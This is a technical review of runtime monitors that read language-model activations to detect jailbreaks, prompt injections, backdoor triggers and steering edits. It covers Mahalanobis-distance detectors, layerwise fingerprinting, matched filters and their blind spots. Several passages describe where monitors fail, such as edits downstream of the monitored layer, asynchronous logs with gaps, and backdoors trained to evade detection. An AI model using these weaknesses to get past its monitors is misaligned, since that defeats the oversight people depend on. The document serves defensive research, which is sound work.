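# Detecting anomalous or tampered activations in language models at runtime

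## What an activation monitor sees, and what counts as tampering

A large language model produces text by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through a long series of computations. An activation monitor reads some of these numbers while the model is in use, and raises an alarm or blocks the output when they look wrong. Developers like the idea because activations can carry information that the text does not yet show, and reading them takes little extra computation since the model produces them anyway. Some commercial products already use such monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind monitors that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard, built at Anthropic,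 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both systems look for kinds of misuse that their builders had examples of. A broader and harder aim is to detect activations that are abnormal in some way nobody listed in advance, or that somebody has altered.

### From tokens to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation, or hidden state. After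 the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation. A 1,000-token prompt alone therefore produces 28,000 activations, or about 100 million numbers, and every monitor has to choose which to use. The monitor in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reads the last token of the prompt, where attention can have gathered information from all the earlier tokens, so it produces its result before the answer begins. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer from the middle of the model at every token. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long vector, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the monitor used fewer layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints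 for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) also uses every layer, but scores the change from one layer to the next instead of the activation itself.

Reading the right activations in a live service takes some care. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes the difficulties in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. vLLM processes many users' requests in one batch whose membership changes at every step, so the monitor must track which row of activations belongs to which request and token. For models of the Llama family, vLLM also postpones one of the additions to the residual stream. A program that copied a layer's first output would get the feed-forward network's contribution instead of the running sum, and a detector calibrated on the sum would score the wrong quantity without any error message. Activations also shift slightly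 with batch size and arithmetic precision, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found this noise harmless to monitors that read the prompt.

### From a score to an action

The monitor reduces the activations to a score, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a large open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for running even a small separate language model as the judge. Builders can instead calibrate an anomaly detector on trusted inputs alone (Min and colleagues use 200). It computes a score that grows as an activation departs from normal, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean of the data in units of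 the data's spread in each direction. Both methods raise an alert when the score passes a threshold.

The operator decides what happens next. A probe in Khatri's software can return one of three verdicts: continue, flag or abort. If the probe runs inline, generation waits for it and it can stop the response, though in vLLM at least one more token usually comes out first. If it runs asynchronously, it works on copies in a queue and adds no delay, but its verdict comes too late to stop the response, so it can only write to a log that a person may review later. When the queue overflows, the default setting discards the oldest entries, so a busy service's log will have gaps. The operator must also decide whether an inline probe that takes too long should fail open, which lets the response continue unchecked, or fail closed, which cuts it off.

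A system can respond to a serious alarm by blocking the answer or by checking the exchange again. The system of Min and colleagues withholds the answer and returns a safe stock message. Cunningham and colleagues screen every exchange with the probe and pass suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. They then decide by a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. The first monitor can be wrong quite often if its alarms only trigger a second check. When they ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal.

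### Measuring a detector

Suppose a monitor gives five harmless requests scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four attacks scores of 3.5, 5, 7 and 8. If it flags requests that score above 4.5, it flags three of the four attacks, a detection rate (or recall) of 75%, and one of the five harmless requests, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false positive but cuts the detection rate to 50%. Lowering it to 3.2 catches every attack but flags 40% of the harmless requests.

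AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless request. The example contains 20 such pairs and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because a service has to pick one threshold, and when attacks are rare, the false alarms at that threshold can easily outnumber the true ones. Min and colleagues set their threshold to flag 10% of clean inputs and got average false positive rates of 12 to 16% in their backdoor tests. Those rates, about one clean input in seven, are too high for a company to refuse every flagged request. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05%, but that is a share of all traffic, including harmful requests,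 so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Writing to the residual stream

Anyone with access to the running computation can change activations as well as read them. The usual way is activation steering:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed at some layer and token. The steering vector v has as many entries as h and points in a direction associated with a concept or behaviour, and α sets the steering strength. The next layer receives h' = h + αv. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), v is (0, 1, 1) and α is 2, then h' is (2, 1, 2.5). Steering doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

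In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) compute a vector v for a concept such as London. They run the prompt "Tell me about London", record the activation at its last token, and subtract the average activation for 152 neutral words. They then add v to the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the layers, with α ranging from 0.5 to 16.

Activations can be read and changed at the same points in the software. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues at IBM, 2026) presents a plug-in that does both, with examples that include monitoring for prompt injection and steering. A monitor that reads layer 10 cannot detect an edit at layer 20 during the same forward pass. It can detect the edit's effects only later, once the altered output has been fed back in as the next token.

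Not every edit is an attack. Researchers routinely steer models in safety tests, and a provider may steer a model that paying customers are using. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would quietly limit the model's usefulness for building frontier language models, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original wording in full, which lists steering vectors, prompt changes and light fine-tuning among the possible methods. Researchers protested, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that flagged requests now go to a less capable model.

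The formula is the same whether a provider applies it under a published policy or an intruder applies it in secret. Tampering therefore means a change to the weights, the activations or the serving software by someone without the authority to make it. Activations contain no record of that authority, so a monitor can report at most that something changed. Determining whether the change was legitimate requires another source, such as a log of approved interventions.

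### Causes of an abnormal activation

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers of generative AI by what they control: the training data, the queries, the outside material a model reads, or the model itself. Applying the same principle to the running service gives five causes of an abnormal activation.

| Cause | What the adversary controls | How it reaches the activations |
|---|---|---|
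| Unusual but honest input | Nothing | Ordinary text through unaltered weights |
| Jailbreak or prompt injection | The prompt, or a document the model reads | Hostile text through unaltered weights |
| Backdoor trigger | Training data or weights, and later a trigger in the input | Text through altered weights |
| Direct edit during the run | The running computation | Numbers written into the network |
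| Swapped model or altered serving software | The service itself | A different computation, possibly with a different monitor |

Honest inputs can also cause problems for a monitor in practice. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones, and that questions from people defending computer systems closely resemble questions from people attacking them. Activations can even be wrong without an adversary. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes servers that share a store of intermediate results to save computation. If the label on a stored result omits, for example, the version of the weights, a server can reuse that result for a request to a differently configured model.

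A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past the restrictions on its output. A prompt injection is a set of instructions meant to override the model's task. The attacker may be able to place it in a web page or document that the model will read, without having access to the conversation. Both attacks work through text alone. The intact model computes every resulting activation, so in a strict sense nobody has tampered with the network.

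A backdoor is tampering done before the model runs. The attacker poisons the training data or publishes a doctored model, and the planted behaviour stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. NIST notes that backdoors can survive later fine-tuning and additional safety training. A detector calibrated on a compromised model also takes that model's activations as its baseline for normal. Min and colleagues found this problem in two of their 56 backdoor tests. In those two, the model showed the planted behaviour on clean inputs too, its activations were nearly the same with and without the trigger, and the detector missed about 77% of the triggered inputs.

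A direct edit to the activations leaves nothing in the prompt for a text filter to find. *TensorCommitments* (2026) lists compromised serving machines and code injected into the serving software among the ways such an edit could happen. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) investigates whether an edit can also push the network into states that no prompt can produce. Such states would distinguish an edit from a jailbreak, which works through the prompt.

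Swapping the model is a different kind of problem because customers of a commercial service pay for a named model but receive only text. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a provider that sends only some requests to another model leaves no sign in any single response, and honest providers run the same model differently enough to make swaps harder to detect by comparing outputs. An activation monitor on the provider's own machines helps little, because whoever swapped the model may also control the numbers the monitor receives.

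These causes reach the network by different routes, so there is no reason to expect one detector to catch them all. Min and colleagues report preliminary evidence that jailbreaks disturb the early layers most, prompt injections the middle layers, and backdoors various depths from the middle onwards. They therefore combine all layers into one score, but they did not test direct edits. Fonseca Rivera and Africa studied direct edits instead, training models to report steering. Their detector caught vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in its training and missed nearly all the others.

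### Five views and four questions

Researchers have proposed five ways to build a detector. The most general measures how far an activation lies from those in a calibration set. A more specialised kind looks for signs of known attacks, such as steering or prompt injection. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether the model produced its output for the usual reasons. Some researchers ask the model whether anything has altered its state. The fifth method recomputes the activations from the same input on a trusted copy of the model and compares the two sets.

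These views differ on four questions. Do networks respond differently to unnatural activations than to natural ones, so that edits can be detected? Can a detector distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless ones? Does it still work when the attacker knows how it works and adapts? And does it work against an insider with legitimate access to the model, the serving system or the monitor itself?

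## The case for measuring distance from normal activations

A detector that measures distance from normal activations needs only ordinary inputs, which are easy to collect. A classifier trained on known attacks needs new examples as new attacks appear, and an attacker may evade it with a single method missing from its training data. Backdoors are harder still, because a company that downloads a backdoored model does not know the trigger and so cannot produce triggered inputs to train on.

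In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious version of this argument. They argue that legitimate requests, though varied, occupy a fairly concentrated region of the space of meanings, and that a hostile prompt has to leave that region to exploit a model's weaknesses. They built a detector from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts in one benchmark, it flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. This result probably overstates how well the detector recognises harm, because the harmless texts were instructions to an assistant and the offensive ones were social media posts. The detector could score well partly by recognising a different kind of text. The premise that harmful inputs are unusual needs its own tests, and *Benchmarking and Improving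 Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) addresses the related problem of failures on unfamiliar inputs.

Their detector also uses vectors from three separate text encoders and not the activations of the model it protects, so it would miss a direct edit to that model. Applying the same argument to the model's own activations covers more causes, because a backdoor or an edit can produce an abnormal activation from an ordinary prompt.

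### From a fitted Gaussian to a distance

To say how far an activation lies from normal, a detector needs a unit of distance. One way to get it is to take the activations h that the calibration set produces at one layer and fit a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. A Gaussian has two parameters. The mean μ is its centre, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Its density at h is

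p(h) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (h−μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h−μ))

where d is the number of dimensions and |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The first two factors are the same for every activation, so taking the logarithm leaves

log p(h) = −½ (h−μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h−μ) + constant

Everything that depends on the activation is now in a single term, the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (h−μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h−μ)

Ranking activations by D² is therefore the same as ranking them from most to least probable under the Gaussian. *ReMaD* (2026) equivalently describes the method as rotating and rescaling the data until every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate, then measuring straight-line distance.

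Suppose an activation had only two numbers, x and y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Compare the points A = (2, 2) and B = (1, −1). In ordinary distance A is twice as far from the mean, at 2.83 against 1.41. With this covariance matrix the formula becomes

D² = (x² + y² − 1.8xy) / 0.19

which gives 4.2 for A and 20 for B. If the Gaussian fits, about 12% of normal activations lie at least as far out as A, and only about one in 22,000 lies as far out as B. A is a somewhat extreme case of the usual pattern, while B breaks the pattern. Neither of B's numbers is odd by itself, so a monitor that checked them one at a time would find nothing.

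The same effect appears in real data. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, ordinary distance from the safe mean gave an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944.

A two-dimensional example is misleading about how far normal points lie from the mean. Under a Gaussian, the average value of D² equals the number of dimensions, so in a model with 3,584 numbers per activation, a normal activation lies at a distance of about 60, and nearly all of them lie between 58 and 62. Normal points therefore form a thin shell around the mean, with almost none near it. Ganguly and colleagues found such a shell in their safe texts. A rule of thumb like "three standard deviations" is useless for this reason, and the threshold has to be set from the scores of clean examples. An activation very close to the mean would also be abnormal, but a detector that flags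 only large distances would miss it.

### From image classifiers to language models

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this distance to the inner layers of image classifiers. The method fits a Gaussian to each class of image, with separate means and a shared covariance matrix, and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest class. With the threshold set to accept 95% of photographs like those the classifier was trained on, it rejected 90.9% of photographs from another dataset, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. This result also depended on two additions to the basic distance. In another test, the distance at the last layer alone detected 54.5% of the images from outside the training dataset, fewer than the earlier method's 86.6%. Combining the distances from all layers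 raised that to 91.5%, and also adjusting each input slightly before scoring raised it to 96.4%.

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) extended the method to transformers in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They trained small language models to sort requests to a dialogue system into known intents, 150 of them in one dataset, and tested whether distance could identify requests that fitted none of them. On that dataset, distance achieved an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for a score based on the classifier's confidence. The errors tended to involve requests that resembled a known intent. For example, one known intent was sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar.

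Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, explained why such close cases are hard. They split the distance into contributions from the separate directions of the covariance matrix:

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

Here λᵢ is the variance of normal data along direction i, and lᵢ is the activation's displacement from the mean along it. For two sets of similar photographs, only the 120 directions with the most variance separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The many other directions contributed about the same amount for both sets and obscured the difference. The AUROC was 0.75.

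Their fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background term:

relative distance = D²(nearest class) − D²(all training data together)

Relative distance nearly cancels the directions that all classes share, and the AUROC rose to 0.81. On requests to a dialogue system, with a language model not fine-tuned for the task, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, plain distance did just as well (0.979 against 0.976), so relative distance helps most when the activations contain a lot of irrelevant variation.

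General-purpose language models are in that position, but the fix doesn't apply to them directly because they have no classes. If the defender fits only one Gaussian, the two terms are identical and the score is always zero. The defender would need a second, broader collection of texts to serve as the background.

### Thousands of dimensions and few examples

The covariance matrix is the hard part to estimate. For activations of 3,584 numbers, it has about 6.4 million distinct entries. With 200 clean examples, the data vary along at most 199 directions, and the estimated variance along the other 3,385 is exactly zero. The matrix then has no inverse, and D² is undefined. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that a covariance matrix estimated from only 60 examples gave poor detection, partly for this reason. Even when examples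 outnumber dimensions, the usual estimate overstates the largest variances and understates the smallest. Since the formula divides by variance, an understated variance turns random noise into a large distance.

The simplest remedy is to keep each number's variance and ignore correlations. This diagonal version needs only 3,584 variances, which a few hundred examples can estimate reasonably well. But it discards the correlation that showed point B to be anomalous. In the two-number example, the diagonal D² is 8 for A and 2 for B, so the detector would wrongly rank A as more anomalous than B.

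Shrinkage is a compromise. It mixes the estimated matrix S with a round one that has the same average variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)·S + α·(tr(S)/d)·I

The trace tr(S) is the sum of the variances, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) shows how to choose α from the data to minimize the expected squared error. With α = 0.2, the squared distances in the example become 4.7 for A and 7.1 for B. B still ranks as more abnormal, but by a smaller margin.

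A defender can also discard the directions in which normal data vary least. *ReMaD* does this because those directions magnify noise. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, keeps only the leading directions and also applies shrinkage. However, it fits a second Gaussian to malicious activations, so it needs malicious examples as well as clean data.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the directions in which normal activations vary little. Ren and colleagues found them mostly a source of confusion, but Min and colleagues, whose detector scores the change from layer to layer, report that misbehaviour shows up most clearly in the numbers that clean inputs barely change. Both findings can be true, because a direction with little normal variation gives a strong signal if an attack moves the activation along it and only noise otherwise. Developers cannot tell from clean examples which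 directions a future attack will use.

A single Gaussian also assumes that normal activations form one ellipsoid, but a model that handles poetry, code and tax questions may produce several separate clusters. Local outlier factor relaxes this assumption by comparing the density of calibration points around a new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the activation is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means it is isolated, even if the nearest cluster is loose. The defender has to store the calibration activations and search them for every request.

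A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns to turn complicated data into a simple Gaussian through reversible steps, so it can compute a density for data of almost any shape. This flexibility doesn't guarantee better detection. In a small test by Ren and colleagues on the similar photographs, a one-layer flow reached an AUROC of 0.761, hardly better than the plain Gaussian's 0.749. Subtracting a background flow raised the AUROC to 0.783, still below the 0.810 of relative Mahalanobis distance.

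### What averaging over tokens hides

These methods need one vector per input, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 vectors at every layer. Many detectors average them. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which averaging fails. Each text has two token vectors, which lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in normal texts and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in abnormal ones. No abnormal token is near a normal one, but both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

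AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For each of several directions, it learns which tokens to weight most and compares the weighted result with the same quantity for the whole training set. If all the weights are equal and there are as many directions as dimensions, this reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarise BBC articles, using four other kinds of text as unfamiliar inputs. At thresholds that accepted 95% of BBC articles, the Mahalanobis distance between averages missed 39.7% of the unfamiliar texts and AP-OOD missed 4.7%. The difference was largest for CNN news, the unfamiliar source most like the BBC, where the miss rate fell from 92.2% to 12.9%. The gain was much smaller on English-to-French translation, where AP-OOD missed 70.4% and the best alternative missed 77.1%.

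None of these texts was an attack, but a prompt injection is often one hostile sentence in a long, harmless document, and averaging over tokens dilutes that kind of anomaly. A monitor that uses only the last token's activations avoids the averaging, but it works only if the model's attention has carried some information about the hostile sentence to that token.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

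Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, a detector that Min and colleagues published in April 2026, applies several of these ideas to language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It is based on the hypothesis that activations change in fairly regular steps from layer to layer on a clean prompt, and that some of those steps become abnormal when a trigger or an attack redirects the model. The procedure has five stages.

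1. At the last token of the prompt, compute the difference between each pair of neighbouring layers, δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ.
2. Score every layer with a diagonal Mahalanobis distance. Subtract from each number in δ_ℓ its mean over the clean examples, divide by its standard deviation, and take the length of the resulting vector. This gives one score per layer, s_ℓ.
3. Put the layers on a common scale by subtracting each layer's average clean score and dividing by the standard deviation of its clean scores. The prompt is now a list z of 28 to 48 numbers, one per layer.
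4. Combine them with a second Mahalanobis distance, D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)). Here z̄ is the clean average, and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix between layers after Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
5. Set the threshold from 200 clean examples. Leave out each example in turn, refit the covariance matrix on the other 199, and score the one left out. The threshold is the score that 10% of the clean examples exceed.

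The two-stage design works with only 200 examples. That is too few to estimate correlations among the thousands of numbers within a layer, so the design ignores those and models only the correlations among the few dozen layers. Several layers that are each slightly abnormal can then produce a high score together. The extra arithmetic is trivial, and throughput stayed within 0.1% of the unmonitored model's.

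The core experiment used 56 combinations of backdoor, task and model. The planted behaviour was either an insult or a refusal to answer. Without a detector, the triggers worked about 98 to 100% of the time. The table shows the averages with the detector in place.

| Model | Triggered inputs missed, all 14 tests | Same, without the excluded model | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | none excluded | 15.2% |
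| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | none excluded | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |

Min and colleagues lead with averages that exclude two models because both misbehaved even on clean inputs, where the method assumes a backdoor stays dormant. But the method is meant for people who don't know whether their model is compromised, so they couldn't exclude such cases. The higher averages, which include both models, are a better guide to what they should expect.

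The false positive rates of 12 to 16% exceed the 10% target. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. The procedure may also contribute, because when it leaves out an example, it refits only the covariance between layers. The means and standard deviations within each layer still come from all 200 examples, including the one under test. That would make clean calibration scores slightly lower than the scores of new clean inputs.

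Using all the layers avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one. A simpler version that read only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of triggered inputs on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.9% for the full method. But combining layers can also obscure a strong signal from one layer, as averaging over tokens can. On Llama-3, the full method missed 30% of triggered inputs for one refusal backdoor, while the single-layer version missed 0.5%.

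How well distance works also depends on the kind of backdoor. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), Mahalanobis distance on activations achieved an AUROC above 0.94 for a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, but performed close to chance in a harder test.

The same procedure, applied to models without backdoors, caught 92 to 100% of jailbreaks that told the model to play an unrestricted AI, 65.5 to 99% of those that appended computer-generated gibberish, and 62 to 100% of gentler role-play requests. False positive rates were 13 to 22%. In the most informative test, a control using harmful requests in plain language with no jailbreak, the detector flagged 27% of the requests on Llama-3 and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. A classifier trained on labelled examples separated the same requests almost perfectly on both models, with an AUROC of 0.986 on Llama-3,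 compared with 0.647 for the distance score. The activations therefore contained the information, but distance from normal was a poor way to extract it on Llama-3, the smaller model. However, the classifier needed labelled examples for each attack and ran the model 65 to 113 times per prompt.

To test the detector on prompt injection, Min and colleagues inserted instructions into emails and programming questions. The detector caught every instruction written in ordinary language, on all four models. On Llama-3, one email scored 3.5 without the injection and 19.0 with it, against a threshold of 5.15. Longer insertions did not get higher scores, so the detector was not simply measuring length. In the printed examples, however, a bracketed label marks each inserted instruction, which makes the task easier. Malicious code hidden in a programming question was harder to find, because code is expected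 there. The detector caught 43% of these insertions on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one case it missed on Llama-3, the injected version scored lower than the clean one.

These injection results required a fresh calibration for each setting, on clean emails or clean programming questions. Calibrating on a general set of instructions did not work for either. "Only clean examples" therefore means clean examples of the traffic the monitor will handle, and an operator has to collect more when users start doing something new. Even with matching data, the score misses some failures. On 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, it was close to chance at predicting which ones the model would get wrong, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.58. When a model gives a false answer to an ordinary question, the input contains nothing unusual to affect its activations.

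### Density depends on the coordinates

All of these detectors treat improbable activations as suspicious. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that this link can fail even for a detector with unlimited data and a flawless density model. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates in which someone happens to record the data. If a reversible function f re-expresses each point x as f(x), the density changes to

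p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |J(x)|

where |J(x)| measures how much f stretches the space around x.

A one-dimensional example shows how a density-based detector's ranking can depend on the way the data are recorded. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 looks like the anomaly. Recording x⁴ instead loses no information, since x can be recovered by taking the fourth root. But the density is now 1/(2x²), which is 50 at x = 0.1 and about 0.6 at x = 0.9, so the detector reverses its ranking. If x² were recorded, the density would be 1 everywhere and the detector could not rank the points.

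Le Lan and Dinh hold that whether something is an anomaly does not depend on the coordinates used to describe it, so a sound method with unlimited data should give the same result in any coordinates. They prove that density cannot meet this standard, because for almost any ranking of the points, some reversible change of coordinates produces densities that match it. Forcing the data into a familiar distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can leave the overall distribution unchanged and still swap the densities of one normal and one abnormal point.

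Shifting, rotating or evenly stretching all the activations doesn't change the squared Mahalanobis distance D², because μ and Σ change to match. The versions used when data is scarce are less stable. Rotation changes the diagonal version, and stretching some coordinates more than others changes the shrunk one. Nonlinear changes like x⁴ alter every version. Transformer layers constantly apply nonlinear changes, which may partly explain why an attack can stand out at one layer but not at another.

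Restricting the features cannot restore the guarantee, even though activations come from a network that has learned to represent meaning and the defender can keep only the layers or directions that matter for the task. Le Lan and Dinh point out that even if every coordinate stood for one relevant property and all the noise were gone, stretching the coordinates one at a time could still produce any ranking.

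It can still make a detector better. The theorem shows that some coordinates mislead, but not whether those of a particular layer in a particular model do. That has to be tested, and in experiments on backdoors, some choices of coordinates worked well against some attacks. The reply is weakest when the attacker supplies the model, because whoever trains a network also shapes its coordinates. Some backdoors trained to evade the fingerprinting method did get past it.

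Scoring with a ratio of two densities avoids the problem. If p describes normal data and q describes a background, a change of coordinates divides both by the same |J(x)|, so p/q stays the same. Relative Mahalanobis distance approximates this, since its two Gaussians are only estimates and would change if they were fitted in curved coordinates. But the defender has to choose q, which means guessing what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh cite a related proof that no test can beat chance at telling a known distribution from a completely unspecified alternative.

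Even a detector calibrated only on clean data depends on some knowledge of attacks. The fingerprinting method uses that knowledge to choose what to measure. Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3, including attention patterns and activation sizes, and found that the change from layer to layer best separated triggered inputs from clean ones.

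## The case for detectors aimed at steering or prompt injection

If every detector depends on some guess about attacks, a defender can make that guess explicit and build the detector around it. A defender who knows which steering vector to look for has to check one direction instead of thousands. A prompt injection gives the model a new task, so a defender can look for signs of a new task. Supporters of aimed detectors argue that knowing what to look for lets these detectors pick up much weaker signals at the same false positive rate.

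### A filter matched to one direction

Suppose that normal activations follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and that an intruder adds αv to one of them. The chance of seeing h after the edit is the chance of having had h − αv before it. Comparing the two explanations of h gives

log [p(h − αv) / p(h)] = α·vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − ½α²·vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Only the first term depends on h, so the detector can rank activations by the score

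s(h) = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

Engineers call this a matched filter. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no detector with the same false positive rate catches more of these edits. The score of a normal activation has mean 0 and variance vᵀΣ⁻¹v. The edit raises the mean by α·vᵀΣ⁻¹v and leaves the variance alone. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

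δ = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Suppose again that an activation has two numbers, x and y, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the edit adds 1 to x only. A monitor that reads only x gets a signal of 1 against noise of 1. The matched filter reads x − 0.9y, which removes the part of x that y predicts. The edit still adds 1, but the noise falls to 0.44, so δ is 2.3.

A detector based on Mahalanobis distance has no v to work with and measures all directions together. For an edited activation,

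D²(h + αv) = D²(h) + 2α·vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) + δ²

The middle term averages to zero, so the edit raises D² by δ² on average. With 4,096 dimensions, D² for normal activations has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. An edit with δ = 6 raises D² by an average of 36, less than half a standard deviation, but it moves the matched filter's score by six standard deviations. The table gives the share of edits each detector would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

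| Edit strength δ | Matched filter | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.4% |
| 17 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% |

A defender can monitor many directions at once. If 1,000 matched filters share the same 0.1% total false-alarm rate, each can raise a false alarm on one activation in a million, which raises its threshold from 3.1 to about 4.8 standard deviations. An edit with δ = 6 along any monitored direction still has an 89% chance of setting off that direction's filter. With a million filters, the chance falls to about 50%.

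These figures come from an illustrative calculation, and real activations will differ from them for several reasons. Benign text can move an activation in the same direction as an edit. For example, a tourist's question about London may look a little like steering with Fonseca Rivera and Africa's London vector. A threshold that permits one false alarm in a thousand depends on such unusual but benign inputs, which a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the data describes poorly. The defender also has to estimate Σ, which is difficult with few examples.

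The listed direction will rarely match the attacker's exactly. If the cosine between them (after rescaling the data so that every direction has variance 1) is 0.5, the filter gets half the signal. An edit with δ = 6 then has an effective δ of 3, and the detection rate drops from 99.8% to 46%. Layers between the edit and the monitor can further change the added vector's direction.

Developers usually train a linear probe on labelled examples instead of computing Σ⁻¹v. When both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where v is the difference between the class means.

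### Probes on known steering directions

*SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) tests simple directional probes against an attack that steers a vision-language model through its input. The attack surrounds a photo with a picture frame trained to push the model's activations along a chosen direction, such as one associated with flattery or an evil persona. The probe projects the activation at the last prompt token onto one direction and raises an alarm when the result falls outside the range seen with an untrained frame. That range is set to allow 5% false alarms.

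On 96 new prompts to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe on the direction that a frame was built for detected 91 to 100% of the attacks. A probe on a random direction detected a median of 6 to 49%, depending on the frame. Probes on other persona directions often fired as well, because the persona directions overlap (their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.48). A control frame of random noise, the same size as the others, set off the probes on at most 7% of prompts, so the probes were responding to the steering and not simply to altered pixels.

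The random directions detected more attacks than the Gaussian calculation would suggest. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would pick up about one sixty-fourth of the signal, and its detection rate would barely differ from the false positive rate. A median detection rate of up to 49% means some of these frames shifted the activations in many directions besides the intended one, so a general detector might have caught them too. The 5% false positive rate is also lenient. If the projections were Gaussian, a probe that catches 91% of attacks at that rate would catch only about half at 0.1%.

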